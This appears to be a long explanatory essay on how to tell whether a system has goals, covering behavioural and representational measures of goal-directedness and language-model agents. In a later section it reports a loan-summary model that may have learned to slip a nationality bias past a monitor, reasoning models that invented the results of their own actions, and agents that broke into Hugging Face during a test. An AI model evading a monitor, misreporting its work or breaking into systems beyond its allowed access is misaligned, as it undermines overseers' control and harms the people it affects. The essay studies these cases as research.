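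| Moves so far | Probability of these moves if it wants the mug | If it wants the glass | Probability that it wants the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| left, left | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| left, left, right | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.80 |

The calculation uses the whole plan, not just the direction of travel. If a chair stood in the way and the best route to the mug began with a step to the right, that step would fit both goals equally well and so wouldn't favour either. Baker and his colleagues showed people animations of a shape moving past obstacles toward several possible targets, and asked which one it was heading for. A model of this kind matched people's answers closely, especially when it included the possibility that the shape changed its goal on the way.

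An action is evidence about beliefs as well as goals. If the robot takes two steps to the right, the calculation gives a 6 per cent chance that it wants the mug. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the robot wrongly remembers the mug as being on the right, the probability that it would take those two steps if it wanted the mug is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10. The chance that it wants the mug then rises to 14 per cent.

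### An agent or a device

Inverse planning finds the most likely goal on a list, but it assumes that the system has one of those goals. It would also give a 94 per cent probability that a marble that rolled left twice wants the mug. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) dealt with this by adding a rival explanation, that the system is a device. They describe an agent by what it is trying to achieve, and a device by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. They start by treating the two explanations as equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to compare how well each predicts the behaviour.

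Some of the following examples come from Dennett. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws give a simpler explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. One of the networks in AlphaGo only reacts to the current board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the huge list of connection weights a mechanical description would need.

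They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle chose its direction based on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. Modelled as an agent, it headed for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The odds below come from their published likelihoods.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
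|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | device | nearly 300 million to 1 |
| straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect journey to the magenta one, because it is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. The device explanation's better result on random steps is less meaningful, because both explanations predicted those steps slightly worse than giving each direction a one-in-four chance.

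The result also depends on which kinds of agent are allowed. In another test, the triangle set off toward the magenta balloon and then turned back to the green one. Treating the triangle as a device explained this path better than treating it as an agent with a fixed goal, but treating it as an agent that could change its goal explained the path much better than either.

The two explanations aren't really exclusive. A device can follow any rule, including a program that plans routes to balloons, and the kitchen robot is presumably such a device. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that if computing time is ignored, describing an agent as a device takes only a limited amount of extra text, and they suggest penalising computing time. They therefore measure whether mentioning a goal makes the behaviour easier to describe, which is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern.

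### The rock in the pipe

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that a system is an agent if it would follow a different policy when its actions had different effects. They object that a method based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe for an agent trying to stop the water. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by their definition.

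In their example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse time to learn this, the mouse will switch to going left if it is an agent. It will also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

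These experiments resemble the ones behind Dickinson's criteria for rats, and they can also distinguish means from ends. Suppose that whether the mouse gets cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. If it then ignores changes in the ice, its position was only a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent. They treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because a network can't adapt once it has stopped learning, but its training would have produced a different policy in a different world. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on their definition and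 calls the property functional agency, to distinguish it from anything that involves conscious experience.

This seems too strict for the kitchen robot. A robot that had stopped learning might drive into the wall if engineers secretly swapped the controls of its two wheels. But it could still respond sensibly to a moved chair or a mug in a new place, and the definition doesn't say how many kinds of change a system must cope with.

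### A score for the mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a non-agent. The score measures how much better a goal predicts the system's behaviour than chance does. In the paper's example, a mouse at a fork sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes toward it 80 per cent of the time.

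They start by giving cheese a utility of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. They then construct a range of model mice that care about this utility to different degrees but are otherwise as random as possible. A model mouse goes toward the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β is how strongly utility affects its choices. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes to the cheese. The model that best predicts the real mouse has β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's choices, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

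(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

The score is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. A score of 0.19 nats is 0.28 bits, the same as the saving per turn in the record of the robot at the fork.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Scores also grow with the number of choices. A mouse that was right 80 per cent of the time at ten separate forks would score 1.9, more than a perfect mouse at one fork, so the score measures how much evidence there is for a goal rather than how much the mouse wants the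 cheese.

If the goal is unknown, the method can search for the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid where an agent had to reach a target area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest squares, and this behaviour fit the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

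### Looking for goal-directedness inside a network

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to recognise goal-directed systems. They began with policies for small artificial worlds, some random and others nearly optimal for a randomly chosen reward. They defined a policy's goal-directedness as the probability that it came from the nearly optimal group divided by the probability that it came from the random group. If a classifier gives a policy a 0.9 probability of being from the nearly optimal group, the policy's score is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

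They also compared policies trained on sparse rewards, which come in only a few situations, with policies trained on rewards in every situation. A robot rewarded only for handing over the mug has to take many unrewarded steps first, so it needs to look further ahead than one rewarded at every step.

To test the idea on a language model, Xu and Rivera further trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, others from only ten tokens, and others from only one. The classifier learned to distinguish the copies by their internal activity. When tested on copies trained on a different set of problems, it still ranked the one-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token copies and then the rest. Xu and Rivera call this evidence preliminary.

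The classifier was probably not detecting goals. All the copies were learning to predict each token from the text before it, and having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't require a model to plan further ahead. The result does show that a type of training can leave a recognisable trace in a network's activity.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, partly because different networks can do the same job in very different ways. But their probes used the weights, whereas the probes that recovered the Othello board used a network's activity while it was running. A network that only sorts points into two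 groups may also not have a goal to find.

Rajcic and Søgaard have better evidence from biology. In 2024 Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found that cells in mouse brains tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that a mouse doesn't need to represent a goal explicitly in order to reach it. This challenges the view that every goal is a stored picture of the outcome. However, a signal that the mouse is halfway to its goal doesn't specify what the goal is, so something else in the mouse must determine where it is going.

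### Every behaviour maximises something

Any sequence of movements maximises some utility function, because we can define one that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that one could say a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If everything has a goal in this sense, we learn nothing about a robot by saying that it has one.

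Each measure addresses this problem. A utility function that just lists the movements doesn't make the behaviour any easier to describe, and Orseau's method can penalise it for its length. MacDermott and colleagues let the goal depend only on chosen variables, such as where the cheese ends up, not on the system's own movements. Kenton and colleagues don't count the rock as an agent because it wouldn't adapt.

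Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that simplicity can't always determine which goal explains an agent's behaviour. A mouse that always avoids cheese may dislike cheese and choose well, or like cheese and always make the worst choice. Both descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour in every situation. With people, we rule out the second kind of description by assuming that nobody always chooses what they like least. With a simple machine that gives each outcome a number and picks the lowest, the question may not arise, since we can call the numbers penalties and say that the machine chooses well.

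### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard offer several cases meant to show how the behavioural measures go wrong. In one, the mouse is looking for cheese in a grid that has none, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in the grid without cheese, 0 is also the highest possible score, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues also say that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't necessarily mean there isn't one. The black hole also gives a score of 0 if every move leads to an equally good outcome, because every model mouse then chooses at random. A score from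 the empty grid can't show whether the mouse wants cheese, but an experimenter could learn more by putting some cheese back.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. It may want the cheese now or be content to wait. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by offering a different cheese, but each answer leaves room for a more detailed question. This matters in practice. In the cliff experiment, an agent that was trying to reach any of several squares looked as though it wanted only the nearest ones.

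Adding a second mouse makes the calculations much harder. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while the other may be reasoning about the first mouse in the same way. Rajcic and Søgaard say the number of possibilities soon becomes unmanageable. This makes the measures less useful outside small examples, but a goal can exist even if it is too difficult to calculate.

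They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system. They don't reject the measures as practical tools but would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with many agents.

### Does being relative make goals unreal?

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They say an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a choice by the observer, and they call these choices together a reference frame. For example, someone studying a person with a stick could count the stick as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change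 of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Kenton and colleagues accept that their method depends on which variables a researcher includes. Their example is a learning system with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed diagram shows the system as two agents, and a simpler one shows it as a single agent. Both are accurate. But a third diagram, which includes the critic as an agent and leaves out the actor's choices, wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

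Speed is relative too. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre a second on a train moving at 30 is moving at 1 metre a second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Speed is still real, because once we choose a frame, the answer no longer depends on us. The same is true of the mouse's score of 0.19. The comparison isn't perfect, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues say they don't yet have a precise definition of their frames. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, though they suggest that predictive power could be used to choose one.

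Some philosophers would go further and say that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although in practice we can't do without talking about them. Fodor and Lepore discuss this view in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* The measures don't support it. If goals were only a way of talking, it would be hard to explain why assuming a robot has a goal lets us predict what it will do after someone moves the chair. The patterns Dennett describes are real enough to explain why such predictions succeed.

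However, MacDermott and colleagues point out that when goals are attributed by prediction alone, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different surroundings. They suggest that understanding a network's inner workings could give more stable results. In the kitchen robot, a stored description of the wanted state would explain why treating the robot as wanting a mug predicts its behaviour, and could show when it will stop doing so. For example, if the part that recognises mugs accepts any white cylinder, the prediction will fail when the robot encounters a white, cylindrical salt cellar.

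Some questions about the robot's goal may still have no answer. If it has only ever fetched one mug, its memory and behaviour may not settle whether it wants that particular mug or any mug like it. People's goals can be indefinite in the same way. Someone who asks for water may not have decided between still and sparkling, even though they definitely want water.

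## Goals in language-model agents

Suppose engineers replace the kitchen robot's planner with a language model. A program sends the model a prompt containing the request and a description of the room, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the prompt and asks for the next action. Engineers call this a language-model agent. If the agent fetches the mug, its goal could be any of three things.

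The model first learned to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, so its goal might be to predict text well. Its makers then trained it further, often to be helpful, honest and harmless, which might have given it a lasting aim such as being helpful. Or its goal might be the task in the prompt, which here is to bring the water. These goals would lead to different behavior if someone asked for a mug of bleach to drink. An agent whose only goal was the task would bring the bleach, one with a lasting aim of avoiding harm would refuse, and one that only predicted text would do whatever usually comes next in stories like this.

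### Predicting text and planning ahead

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention reducing training loss, the measure of a model's prediction errors, as an obvious candidate for a language model's goal, but they doubt that it is a goal in the psychological sense. Similarly, animals don't think about spreading their genes, though one could call that every animal's goal. Training loss resembles DQN's score, because a model in use keeps writing as before even though nobody is measuring its errors.

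Training on prediction can still produce states directed at something else, and rhymes provide the best evidence of this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by researchers at Anthropic that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme first and writes toward it, rather than looking for one only at the last word. After the model read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a pattern for "rabbit" was active before it wrote its next line, about a starving rabbit. When the researchers altered the planned word, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

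Hanna and Ameisen say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word both leads it to write that word and shapes the words before it. A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "The capital of Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" doesn't shape the words before it. They tested the Qwen-3 models for both effects with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model must already represent "accountant" as the coming word. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably. When the researchers switched off its internal features for "accountant", it became less likely to write "an". When they strengthened such features in models that had failed, those models often improved. In rhyming couplets, however, even the larger Qwen models seldom planned far ahead.

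Being able to read a rhyme from a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in large models from three families. When they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept relying on the last word of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, so how common planning seems may depend on the test.

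A language model's plan for a rhyme lasts only one line, but like a difference-engine's stored description, it represents an outcome that doesn't exist yet and affects the steps toward it. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a poor description of what happens inside the model, though it fairly describes how the model first learned.

### Does the agent try its best?

An agent that fails at the task in its prompt may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this score:

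goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose an agent would earn 2 points by playing randomly and 10 by fully using its abilities. If it actually earns 7, its score is (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.625. A weak agent that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

The tasks involved three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. An agent could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent.

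| Task | What the agent had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | build the tallest possible two-block tower | estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | listing arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | do the same and also build the towers, despite random slips and irrelevant text | those three, and building a given arrangement |
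| Combined | do all this without being told the heights | all five |

The researchers ran simulations to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. For the tallest-tower task, they took the errors the model had made when it only had to estimate a height, added them to the real heights, and worked out which two blocks it would then have chosen.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Their scores seemed slightly below 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, although the difference was too small to be certain. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

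Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then continued without doing so. Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter.

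The researchers assume that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks. If it was careless there too, they underestimated its abilities and its score is too high. A low score is also hard to interpret, because a model may stop measuring because it has learned to keep its answers short. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the results of their own actions.

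### An agent in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of an agent and examined the network inside it. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. It received a complete text map of a grid and moved one square at a time toward a square marked G.

On 7-by-7 grids, 97 per cent of the agent's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Walls also made the task harder: all of the agent's moves were right in open grids, but only 67 per cent were right in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to where the goal was rather than favouring a particular direction.

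When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how to use keys and doors.

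They then trained probes on the network's activity. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network used as a probe correctly identified what was in 76 per cent of the squares, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler probe. The resulting map usually marked the right squares as the agent and the goal, but it also marked some of their neighbours and often missed walls. Even on the largest grids, the best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were each less than two squares off on average.

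An imprecise map could explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. But some of this agreement is probably chance. In a grid with few walls, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so many moves will be right even on an inaccurate map. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than the recovered map, which suggests that the probe missed some of the network's information about the grid.

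The agent wrote out some reasoning before each move, and the probes recovered different things before and after it.

| What the probe tried to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% right | 60% right |
| Distance to the goal | off by 3.2 steps | off by 2.7 steps |
| Next move | 42% right | 66% right |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7% right | less than before |

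Guessing at random would get the next move right 25 per cent of the time and all five moves about 0.1 per cent of the time. The second figure is too easy to beat, because routes often continue in a straight line. Still, the activity seems to contain a rough plan before the agent starts reasoning. After the reasoning, it contains less information about the room and more about the next move. That isn't very surprising, since the agent has usually chosen a move by then.

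The researchers did not show that the recovered map or plan causes the agent's moves. For pairs of grids that required different moves, they copied the network's activity on one grid into its run on the other. Copying activity at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying it at all layers did, but only when they copied it at the text of the grid or at the last token before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about a grid is close to showing it a different grid, so it doesn't show which part of the activity the agent uses. This evidence is weaker than that for the Othello network, where editing the representation of a disc changed which moves the network made.

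### Aims from later training

The useless key shows that something besides the task in the prompt can affect what an agent does. It doesn't show that the agent wanted the key, because training can also produce reflexes without a goal behind them.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which then made the decision. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been trying to pass on its preference without the monitor detecting it, or it may only have learned a habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow.

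They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. An experimenter could tell the loan model that nobody is monitoring the summaries. If the model then began to mention nationality openly, this would be evidence that it had been avoiding the monitor. If nothing changed, a habit would be the simpler explanation, though the model might not have believed the experimenter.

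### Keeping to a task

Persistence is one of the oldest signs of a goal, and language-model agents have become much more persistent. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

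A 16-hour job is one that would take a person 16 hours, though an agent may finish it much faster. A job of that size still has many steps, and the agent must recover from its mistakes without losing track of what it is doing. It can do this partly because the program around the model keeps the task in the prompt and repeatedly requests another action. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents are still prone to drift from their goals in long interactions because of distractions and accumulated errors.

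The prompt works much like the stored description in a difference-engine. An experimenter can test it in the same way, for example by changing "mug" to "glass" in the prompt. An agent that passes many such tests has the task as its goal in the same sense that a difference-engine has a goal. But the goal may belong to the model, the program and the prompt together, rather than to the model alone.

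### Imitating someone with a goal

Language models learned from text by people who wanted things, so they may be producing what such people would write without wanting anything themselves, just as a novelist can write a murderer's diary without wanting to kill anyone. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that fluent language makes people see a mind behind it. A more consistent chatbot might only make the illusion stronger. The researchers accept that some systems can pursue specified goals with some independence, but call these systems "agentic tools" because their objectives still come from people.

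Critics also point out that a model may give conflicting answers to different users or to different wordings of a question, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs or desires. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) replies with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that training might produce something like beliefs even though it rewards only prediction, because an accurate picture of the world helps with predicting text. This shows that models could have such states, but researchers would still have to find out whether they do.

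Inconsistency across prompts is mainly evidence against a lasting goal that the model carries between conversations. It is weaker evidence against a goal within a single task, because the kitchen robot's goal can be a mug in the morning and a plate in the afternoon. List proposes a test that fits the single task better. A state causes an action in the relevant sense if the agent wouldn't act that way without the state, and would still act that way in similar circumstances with it. The grid agent does fairly well when this test is applied to the position of G, since its route depends on that position and rotating the grid doesn't matter, but nobody has yet found a state *inside* the network that passes.

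Smith and colleagues raise the harder problem that we may know neither what a language model believes nor what it wants. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. For example, we can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. We could tell the robot where the mugs are and see which cupboard it opens, but the new prompt may also change what it wants, or lead it to play a character who wants something else. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, it had to infer what they wanted from their behaviour, reasoning and messages.

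It is easier to tell what goal a system has from its actions than from conversation. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have no good way to decide which statement to believe, but if an agent says it is looking for a mug and keeps opening the freezer, we have a reason to doubt it. Imitating someone who has a goal also differs less from having the goal when the imitator has to act. An actor who plays a cook on stage may really make an omelette, and then has to turn down the heat if it starts to burn. An agent that imitates a helpful person fetching a mug has to find the mug and get round any chair in the way. The imitation matters more for what the agent does later, because it may drop the goal as soon as something in the prompt suggests a different character.
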